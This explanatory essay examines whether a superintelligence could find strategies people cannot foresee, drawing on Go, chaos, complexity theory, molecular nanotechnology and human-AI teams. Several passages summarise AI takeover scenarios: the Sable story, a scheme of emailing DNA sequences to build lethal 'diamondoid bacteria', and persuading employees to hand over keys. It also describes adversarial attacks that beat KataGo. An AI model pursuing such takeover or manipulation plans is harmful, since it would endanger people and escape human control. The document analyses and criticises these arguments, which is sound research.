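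The chess comparison leaves out how we know that Stockfish will win. It has won an enormous number of games, and we know that it is trying to win. No superintelligence has a record like that, and we might not know what one was trying to do. We could define a superintelligence as something that nearly always achieves its goals, but then we would have to find out whether a particular AI system met that definition. A December 2025 review in Lawfare says the book hasn't settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

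Mowshowitz agrees with most of the book, but would say that everyone *probably* dies. He picks out three steps in the Sable story that a critic could question: the AI's many copies have to work together, the AI has to get well ahead of other AI systems, and people have to fail to organise a response. All three depend at least partly on circumstances, so being good at finding surprising moves might not be enough.

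### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by an AI came in March 2016, when AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

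One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from millions of positions in human games to estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. David Silver, who led the project, looked up the estimate for move 37, and it was 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search found that the move led to good positions.

The estimate means that people would rarely play the move, not that they couldn't. If every turn offered one move like this, a person who made 100 moves a game would play one about every hundred games. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also estimated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost that game, though it won the match 4–1.

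Professional players did not foresee move 37, but they later understood it and copied many of AlphaGo's other ideas. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a stronger Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it improved quickly after AlphaGo, and players tried more new moves. The explanation of move 37 came too late to help Lee, who had to answer the move within minutes.

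### Telling men from women by their eyes

A pattern in eye photographs went unexplained for longer. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They also tested whether the network could identify a patient's sex, which eye doctors didn't know how to do from a photograph. Given photographs of a random man and a random woman, both new patients, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

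Poplin and his colleagues could show roughly which parts of the image mattered, but they couldn't say how male and female eyes differed. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues identified some of the differences. They trained their own network, looked at which areas of the images it relied on, and listed 14 possible differences. Tests on two further sets of images confirmed five of them, including that the blood vessels in men's retinas branch more. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 eye doctors, who had previously done no better than chance, and the doctors' guesses improved greatly.

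Doctors may have missed these differences partly because they had no reason to look, since they can ask their patients. But the study shows that thousands of experts can miss a useful pattern in plain view for more than a century. People also needed five years and another neural network to explain part of the pattern. A pattern in how people respond to persuasion might be just as hard to notice, and an AI system could use it long before anyone explained it.

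### How far beyond experts AI could go

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a draft of a paper published the following year, Kaj Sotala considers how much better than human experts an AI could become. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. For example, a firefighter recognises a typical garage fire at once. To rescue somebody from an awkward place, the firefighter may have to imagine where to attach a harness and what it would do to the person's body.

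Research suggests that experts' mental simulations involve only about three causes and six steps. Sotala describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would change after communism using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He was mostly right, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. An AI with a larger working memory could include many more causes and, whenever a forecast failed, add ones it had missed, such as the government's reluctance.

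A small improvement in simulation might make a large difference. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala cites, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors, since some of them divided only a few hours a day among many questions.

AI might also find patterns in areas where human experts do badly. People develop reliable intuition only where the same signs keep leading to the same results and they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this kind of feedback, but parole officers and stockbrokers mostly don't. Tools can make an area more predictable, as modern meteorology did for weather forecasting, which had largely been guesswork. Sotala thinks individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and cites a program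 that judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends did.

People with tools can also do much of this. Economists already run models with thousands of variables, and people wrote the Facebook program. Sotala's argument is strongest for abilities that people can't easily hand over to a separate program, such as following several lines of research at once and combining the results. He says that no single plan could cover every possibility, and he expects an AI to win as a good chess player does, by adapting better at each turn.

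### Whether the argument predicts anything

Critics complain that unpredictability can be used to defend any claim about superintelligence. If somebody doubts that a superintelligence could take over a power grid from a sealed computer, a believer can always reply that it would find a way nobody has thought of. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

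Even if a superintelligence could find strategies that people cannot predict, it may not be able to do everything. *Strong uncontainability* accepts that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because we know the rules of chemistry so well. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that physics leaves so few options for energy that people have probably at least considered whatever a superintelligence would build. Some things, such as the weather months ahead, may also be impossible for any intelligence to forecast.

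Yudkowsky has also made at least one specific prediction that came true. Mowshowitz recalls him saying that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, and many people calling this crazy. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, then did much more than that. This is a good answer to people who dismiss predictions for sounding like science fiction. But it also counts against the third step of the argument, because Yudkowsky named the ability in advance and people got it as a tool.

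Another objection is that some positions have no winning move. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a chess game in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns, and an ordinary player with a full set of pieces would beat it easily. But a stronger player can sometimes overcome a smaller handicap. Chess programs that start without a knight have beaten grandmasters in fast games, so people are apt to underestimate how large a handicap a stronger player can overcome.

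Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that a superintelligence in a lost position might bribe the referee, provided there is a referee it can reach. But if he gave the same reply however few options the system had, no result could count against his view. *Real is rich* avoids this problem by allowing for systems whose options are so limited that people can know they are safe. The question then is how few options a particular system has, which engineers can investigate.

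### From games to the world

Surprising moves in games may also be weak evidence of what an AI could do outside them. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Nobody can run a million trial elections to learn political strategy the same way. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI would have much of an advantage in long-range strategy.

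Sotala answers that a system can learn a lot from records. Chess players improve by studying old games and guessing the master's next move, and an AI could do the same with recorded conversations and email lists. He also thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security with little access to the outside world, though he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. This makes surprising attacks on software more likely than surprising plans for running a country. Learning from records doesn't remove the difficulty, because old emails don't show how somebody would have replied to a different message.

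A system can be superhuman at a task without being better at every part of it, as Stockfish is at chess. In a *fortress*, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that people can often see this when Stockfish can't, and that they can solve some chess problems hundreds of moves long because every move is forced. A commenter replied that programmers could probably fix the problem with fortresses, but that it hadn't been worth the extra complexity.

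### Go programs with a blind spot

The best evidence that superhuman programs have exploitable weaknesses comes from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program against a copy of KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it.

In Go, you capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary makes a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. Giving KataGo more time helped only partly, and the adversary still won about 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without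 a computer's help.

Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, by KataGo's developers, added examples of the attack to the program's training. Tseng's team built the other two, training one version through repeated rounds of attack and defence and another with a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat the three versions in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the same trick.

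These results show that people with tools can surprise a superhuman program too. But a computer had to find the trick, by playing a great many games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses. A hostile superintelligence might not let anybody practise against it, and might notice if it kept losing in the same way. The trick also illustrates Yudkowsky's worry, because thousands of people had played or studied KataGo and none had seen that such a simple strategy would beat it.

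### What would count against it

People could test the argument on strong AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. Suppose a company wants to know how an AI system might break into its network. It could ask security experts, with the best tools they have, to list every method they can think of. It could then let the AI system attack a copy of the network a hundred times and count how many of the successful methods were on the list. If experts continued to list nearly all of the successful methods as the systems became more capable, the argument would look much weaker. A growing share of unlisted methods would support it.

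The company could also ask the experts to explain each unlisted method afterwards. If they could usually do so within a day, the surprises would resemble move 37, and the defenders could fix each weakness. Methods that still made no sense after months would be the first real evidence of strategies we cannot understand. So far, people have generally been able to explain the surprises in Go and in eye photographs, although it sometimes took years.

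A high score on the list would still leave some risk. If the experts had listed 95 of 100 successful methods, the company would be well prepared for most attacks, but an attacker who could choose among all 100 would use one of the five the experts missed.

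## Limits that hold for any intelligence

Defenders can ignore some attacks because no attacker, however intelligent, could carry them out. An attack might depend on a forecast nobody can make, a calculation that would take longer than the Sun will last, or a fact the attacker cannot learn. But a limit that holds for everyone narrows the gap between a superintelligence and people with tools only if people are already close to it. Neither a jet nor a bicycle can exceed the speed of light, for example, but both are so far below it that the limit doesn't reduce the jet's advantage.

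### Predicting a pinball

In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a finite time. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how soon this can happen in a simplified game where a ball bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide.

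Two balls set off in the same direction, a tiny distance *d* apart, and hit the first disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is round, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the radius. Bouncing doubles this, so the balls' paths then differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing a gap of width *L*, the balls are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d* with these measurements. So each bounce multiplies the error by about 5, and *N* bounces multiply it by about 5ᴺ.

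Each bounce multiplies an error by five, so 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An error of one atom's width, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, which is enough for a ball that should hit the centre of a disc to miss it altogether. More precise measurement helps little. An error of a tenth of a millimetre outgrows the disc's radius at the fourth bounce, and an error 1,000 times smaller does so at the eighth. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because the geometry is already simple.

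Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible error, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the speed of an object. For something as heavy as a pinball, this principle alone would allow someone to predict about 22 bounces, which is still a low limit. But the atoms in the ball and the discs are always vibrating, so the achievable limit is probably closer to 12.

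The weather is chaotic too. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages. AI has since improved on this. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its program GenCast gave better forecasts than the leading conventional system up to 15 days ahead. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used later weather to correct the starting conditions for a similar program, and its forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. Real forecasts can't be corrected this way, because the later weather hasn't happened yet, but the limit may be higher than meteorologists thought. Even if it is, people with narrow AI can already forecast a good part of the way to it.

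Chaos also rules out some of the stranger stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI's remark slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that ends with machines able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some link in it would be chaotic. Chaos may also make it impossible to find out which message would persuade a particular person by simulating them. Chaos in nerve cells typically spoils predictions in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original.

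But manipulation doesn't require a forecast that detailed. As one reader of Heninger and Johnson objected, ordinary people manipulate each other all the time. A fraudster who sends the same email to a million people doesn't know how any one of them will respond, and needs only a few to pay.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

People can sometimes control what they can't predict. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes this as an example of changing a problem instead of solving it. Skilled pinball players also change the problem. They keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them. A reader of *You can't predict a game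 of pinball* pointed out that their scores can therefore be almost arbitrarily high, however limited their ability to predict the ball's path.

Feedback can keep the ball under control even in the chaotic parts. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, with the camera and the nudges both accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The ball would be only about half a millimetre off course at the next disc, and the player could correct it again, keeping it between the discs indefinitely. A superintelligence that launched the ball with atomic precision but could not adjust it afterwards would lose control after about 12 bounces.

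The ability to keep intervening can matter more than any amount of foresight. Some of Heninger and Johnson's readers argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that somebody has to keep pushing, and that a rival who reacts faster can push back. Both the person steering and the rival need access to the system and a quick response, but neither needs superintelligence, since thermostats and autopilots correct errors without it.

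Even when chaos keeps anyone from predicting far ahead, predicting slightly further than a rival can be a decisive advantage. Someone who can predict seven bounces of a ball will usually win a bet on the seventh against someone who can predict three. But the extra four bounces come from a better camera, which the rival could buy. So in chaotic systems, people with tools can match most of what a superintelligence could predict if they get the same instruments in time.

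### Hard calculations

Even perfect measurements wouldn't make everything predictable. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to work through all its steps. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* says this limits AI as much as it limits people. But he also thinks every such system has "pockets" where a shortcut exists. Nobody could follow every molecule in a balloon, for example, but a simple law relates the pressure of the air to its temperature. His *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* describes scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets. A superintelligence might find many that people have missed. Nobody knows how many useful ones are left, so we can't infer from irreducibility how far ahead of people a superintelligence could get.

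Computer scientists can be more exact about some problems. Take the travelling salesman problem again, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need about 10 million years. Better methods exist, but the fastest one with a guaranteed running time still takes about twice as long for each extra city. With it, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

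The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the work grows polynomially. If P differs from NP, as most mathematicians expect, no method can quickly find the exact best trip for every list of cities. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that this limit applies to a superintelligence too.

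Some critics conclude that AI can't get far ahead of us. The technologist Ramez Naam assumed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the first AI's level. Gwern replies that the first AI could get 100% of its own level by copying itself. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for a venture-capital firm, Adams (2026) argues more broadly that "intelligence" has no technical definition and that complexity theory is a firmer basis for thinking about what AI can do.

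Complexity theory defines "hard" exactly but narrowly. NP-hardness is about solving every possible case exactly, which people rarely need to do. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Real cases also tend to be easier than the worst ones. Simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, but natural proteins have to fold inside living cells, so evolution has kept ones that fold reliably. AlphaFold predicts the structures of many of them well.

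People with computers can use approximations too, and theirs are already nearly optimal for route planning. On a trip of 1,000 kilometres, an error of 0.0474% is about 470 metres, and no superintelligence could save more than that. In chess, by contrast, programs have for decades approximated perfect play much better than people do, although calculating it exactly is infeasible. We therefore can't tell from a problem's NP-hardness who has the better approximation. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve NP-hard problems quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

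A slightly better approximation can also make a large difference. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

Encryption is an important exception, because people design it to be hard to break in ordinary cases as well as the worst ones. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, so here a universal limit favours the weaker side. lazygraduatestudent, an online commenter who studies complexity theory, argues that many problems are hard in practice, but doesn't think this makes AI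 safe.

Nobody has proved that good encryption can only be broken by guessing the key, and attackers often don't need to break it. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has bypassed encryption, such as stealing keys or intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them. A superintelligence that couldn't guess the key might still persuade an employee to hand it over.

### What a falling apple reveals

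A superintelligence would also need evidence, though people disagree about how much. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells a story in which humans stand in for a superintelligence and aliens stand in for us. The average human IQ is 140, and the stars start to flicker, transmitting one bit a second for seven weeks. The bits form a picture, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By studying them, people work out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions of space. Its inhabitants are slow and not very bright, and people eventually take over their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days there.

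Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one bit of evidence can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But 40 bits could in theory single out one possibility from a trillion, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. Someone who ruled out only a quarter of the remaining possibilities with each observation would need about 96 observations, while someone who ruled out half would need 40. The difference is one of degree, but if each observation were a week-long experiment, the more efficient thinker would finish about a year earlier, which could decide a race.

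The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the number of bits matters less than whether they are relevant to the question. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains millions of numbers but almost no information about the room.

In Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, that force would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre, far too little for a webcam to detect. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple about 7 billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

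The video would also fit simpler theories, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume that something about 60 trillion trillion times heavier than the apple was just out of view. The evidence that favours general relativity over Newton is even harder to see, since it includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the essay's pictures are computer graphics, so no viewer could learn from them how real gravity works.

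titotal wins the argument about what the frames could establish. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, which is easier to defend, but considering a theory is not much use without a way to tell that it is true. His broader point, that people extract far less from their evidence than they could, survives the objection.

Some facts leave no trace in the evidence. After a week of conversation, a superintelligence might guess a stranger's age and education, but it could not work out the name of the stranger's first cat, which the stranger's brother would know.

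### Designing molecular machines

An AI with internet access could look up general relativity, so the more practical question is what it could build using known physical laws. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, which makes proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Nobody has built such a factory, or the more peaceful one described in the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, which might fit on a desk and would turn simple ingredients such as natural gas into products with every atom in its proper place.

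If the AI could get the design right by calculation alone, it could act quickly and in secret. The equation for how electrons behave is about a century old, but it is very hard to solve exactly. A single unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If we allow each electron only ten positions in each of the three dimensions, it can be in 1,000 places, and the 28 together have 10⁸⁴ combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

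Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take much longer. Suppose a fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the fast method would take about two years and the accurate one about 19,000 years. Even the accurate method gets an important electrical property of diamond wrong by about 8%.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, describes what happened when researchers tried to take the first step towards a nanofactory, which was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. They designed a tool whose tip would carry the atoms to the surface, bond them to it and pull away. Their calculations showed that the atoms would tend to come away with the tip. In simulations of one version it failed four times out of five, though a later paper claimed that a better simulation worked every time.

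Experiments could have settled the matter, but the physicist Philip Moriarty, who led the only experimental team, gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few blurred images. His team had more success with silicon. On the hard diamond surface, the microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and the team had to move it to a piece of metal each time to repair it. This problem would have been hard to foresee from theory alone.

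AI has since made the calculations much faster. In 2025 Meta and its partners released more than 100 million simulations of molecules, which had taken about 6 billion hours of processor time. Programs that learn from such data can predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, but they generally reproduce its errors. Microsoft addressed those errors the same year with Skala, a program that learned from more accurate calculations and improved the approximation itself, at first mainly for small molecules. Tools like these let chemists discard many more bad designs before going to the laboratory, but they would not have given Moriarty a clear picture of a diamond surface.

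The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but asked titotal whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful device like a nanofactory, and only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but expected the need for experiments to slow the AI down. It would have to use human laboratories, which work at human speed, or spend years building automated ones. Kokotajlo thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year with a whole country's help, though both said they were guessing.

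Disagreements about the limits on a superintelligence are much more about time and access than about what is possible. Living cells are already molecular machines, so physics probably allows molecular machines well beyond anything people can build today. A superintelligence and people with the same simulation programs would face the same delays in the laboratory, which narrows the gap between them. Each experiment would also give defenders another chance to notice a secret project.

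### Which ceilings are low

AI Impacts compares games by how much room they leave above human skill. Noughts and crosses leaves none, predicting a long run of pinball bounces leaves hardly any, and chess leaves a lot, as programs have shown. Other abilities can be sorted in the same way, though the last three judgments in this table are much less certain than the others:

| Ability | What limits it | Room above people with today's tools |
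|---|---|---|
| Planning a delivery route | The best route is the best | Very little |
| Forecasting the weather on a given day next year | Chaos | Almost none |
| Guessing a good encryption key | The number of keys | Almost none, unless there is a shortcut |
| Naming a stranger's first cat | Missing data | None without more evidence |
| Choosing which experiment to do next | How much one result can reveal | Probably a lot |
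| Finding flaws in software | The flaws that exist | Probably a lot |
| Designing molecular machines | Calculation and experiments | Probably a lot, but slow to reach |

Software flaws belong near the bottom because none of the three limits offers much protection. The attacker can often get a copy of the program, run it as often as needed and see at once whether an attack works.

It is less clear whether long-range planning is limited in this way for any intelligence. Barak and Edelman are doubtful about AI strategy because they think nobody can forecast distant events in detail. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts objects that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the same data. It also doubts that people with narrow AI could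 keep up, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The objection seems right, but the data still suggest that being cleverer than one's rivals is not enough to run a country or a company.

A low limit on how well any intelligence can do a task protects defenders only if the attacker can't succeed without doing that task. A pinball player doesn't have to aim at the discs, and an AI that wanted power could likewise avoid plans that depend on predicting next year's weather.

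## People with AI tools against AI alone

People who had to resist an advanced AI would probably have AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that an AI pursuing its own plans would have no great advantage over people with such tools.

### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman divide goals by how soon people can judge the result. They call designing a bridge, writing a program and winning a game of chess *short-term* goals, because people can test the result straight away. Raising a company's value over ten years and taking over the world are *long-term* goals, because nobody can be confident that a plan for either will work until somebody has carried it out.

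They expect AI to surpass people at a lot of short-term work, including programming and hacking. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But that AI would face people with powerful short-term AI, which could help them write software that is much harder to attack. It could overcome these people only if having long-term goals were itself a large advantage.

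Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI pursuing long-term goals would outperform people with AI tools. Events become harder to predict the further ahead they are, partly because of chaos, and eventually even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer more than a chief executive. People might also be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term AI system and use them as tools. The developers of the chess program Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, and Stockfish then beat programs trained by AlphaZero's method.

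Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other consisting entirely of AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could soon see whether market share was rising. To do much better than this, the AI chief executive would need plans that nobody could explain briefly or check along the way, like a chess program giving up its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The board would have to trust the AI chief executive for years, and Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such elaborate plans to be worth much.

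Barak and Edelman support this with the Swedish scores mentioned earlier, which come from army entrance tests. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0 and members of parliament 6.4. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, or 0.85 standard deviations above average, although they earned three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

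No profession could have passed that test, because one standard deviation is about 2 points on this scale, so even a perfect 9 is only two standard deviations above average. The scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 for chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 for those with at least 250, as we would expect if intelligence helps. The differences among all these people are small compared with the gap that might separate them from a superintelligence.

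Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. Another said that scientists pursue distant goals too. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete the proof.

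A long-term goal also doesn't require a long-term plan. A company can revise its plans every month, as a pinball player can correct the ball after every bounce. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 2% a month and the other by 1.5%, the faster one will be about 1.8 times as large after ten years, even if neither looked more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that the human-run firm would have the same AI engineers and so could grow just as fast. That depends on whether the person in charge improves or hinders the AI's decisions.

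### Reinforcement learning since 2022

Barak and Edelman also doubted that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a reward, could produce good long-term planners. In 2022 they wrote that it had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. If the reward comes only after many steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, the system rarely gets far enough to learn anything, like the worker in the 100-step task who can't correct mistakes. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which a company can't do.

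Reinforcement learning has since done much better than they expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a language model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by this method alone. The model could write thousands of words of reasoning before it received a reward, which depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. The method worked partly because the model learned to go back and correct mistakes, so a wrong step no longer had to lead to a wrong answer.

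But mathematics resembles chess in the ways that Barak and Edelman thought important. A program can check the answer immediately, and the model can attempt the same problem repeatedly. This fits their prediction that AI would make the most progress where somebody can grade the work quickly.

Forecasting is harder for them because the results can take months to arrive. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of studies by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes how the British company Mantic used reinforcement learning to improve an open language model. The model's score on Metaculus questions from the spring of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8. Mantic didn't have to wait for events because it used questions that already had answers. The review warns that such tests can be misleading if the answers leak into the information the model is given.

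This method can teach a model to predict events, but it is less useful for teaching it to run a company, because records of past decisions, such as old emails, don't show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. So far, the evidence counts against Barak and Edelman's pessimism about reinforcement learning much more than against their doubts about AI chief executives.

### Whether AI tools are part of human intelligence

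Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Barak and Edelman. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject the idea that people will have to face it as a superior intelligence. They think humans are special because of the tools we have mastered, including AI. A time traveller from the prehistoric savannah would have a brain much like ours, but nobody would expect them to predict an election without our tools. On this view it makes little sense to call AI more intelligent than the people who use it, because better AI makes those people more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather compare how much power each side has.

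The AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence soon, published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* as a reply. It cites a mock paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. The mock paper argues that size has no single scale, since a snake can be 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, the reply says, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though we can't rank him against Einstein.

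This is a good answer to anyone who says that "more intelligent" has no meaning, but a weaker answer to the point about tools. We can reasonably count the train's speed as something a person can do if they are driving it, but not if they are a passenger and the train would arrive just as soon without them. So before we count AI as part of what people can do, we need to know whether the people are contributing anything.

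### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing on the same side. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. He called the format *advanced chess*. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but the advanced match ended 3–3. Kasparov explained that he was better than Topalov at calculating tactics and the computers had cancelled this advantage.

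In 2005 the website Playchess held a *freestyle* tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. According to Kasparov, they won because they were skilled at getting their programs to examine the right positions deeply. He also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. That summer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, by 5½ to ½.

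In 2005 a computer could easily beat a top grandmaster and still lose to a person with a weaker computer. That stopped being true, though nobody can say exactly when. In a 2014 tournament, mixed teams won 53 games and programs on their own won 42, but these totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each took part. Barak and Edelman could find no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the human would have nothing to add.

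People still use chess programs in correspondence chess, where the rules allow them and players have days to think about each move. The players choose the openings and decide which lines their computers should spend hours on. In recent world championship finals, roughly nine in ten games have been draws. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so today's programs may be too close to perfect for a human's help to show in the results.

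### When people make the AI worse

Outside chess, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than people without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. So people usually did better with AI, but on average their involvement didn't improve on the AI's own results.

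The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Adding AI improved on the people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, while adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

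The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI hurt performance on decisions, such as choosing between two diagnoses. It seemed to help with creating things such as text and images, but only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks, and the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

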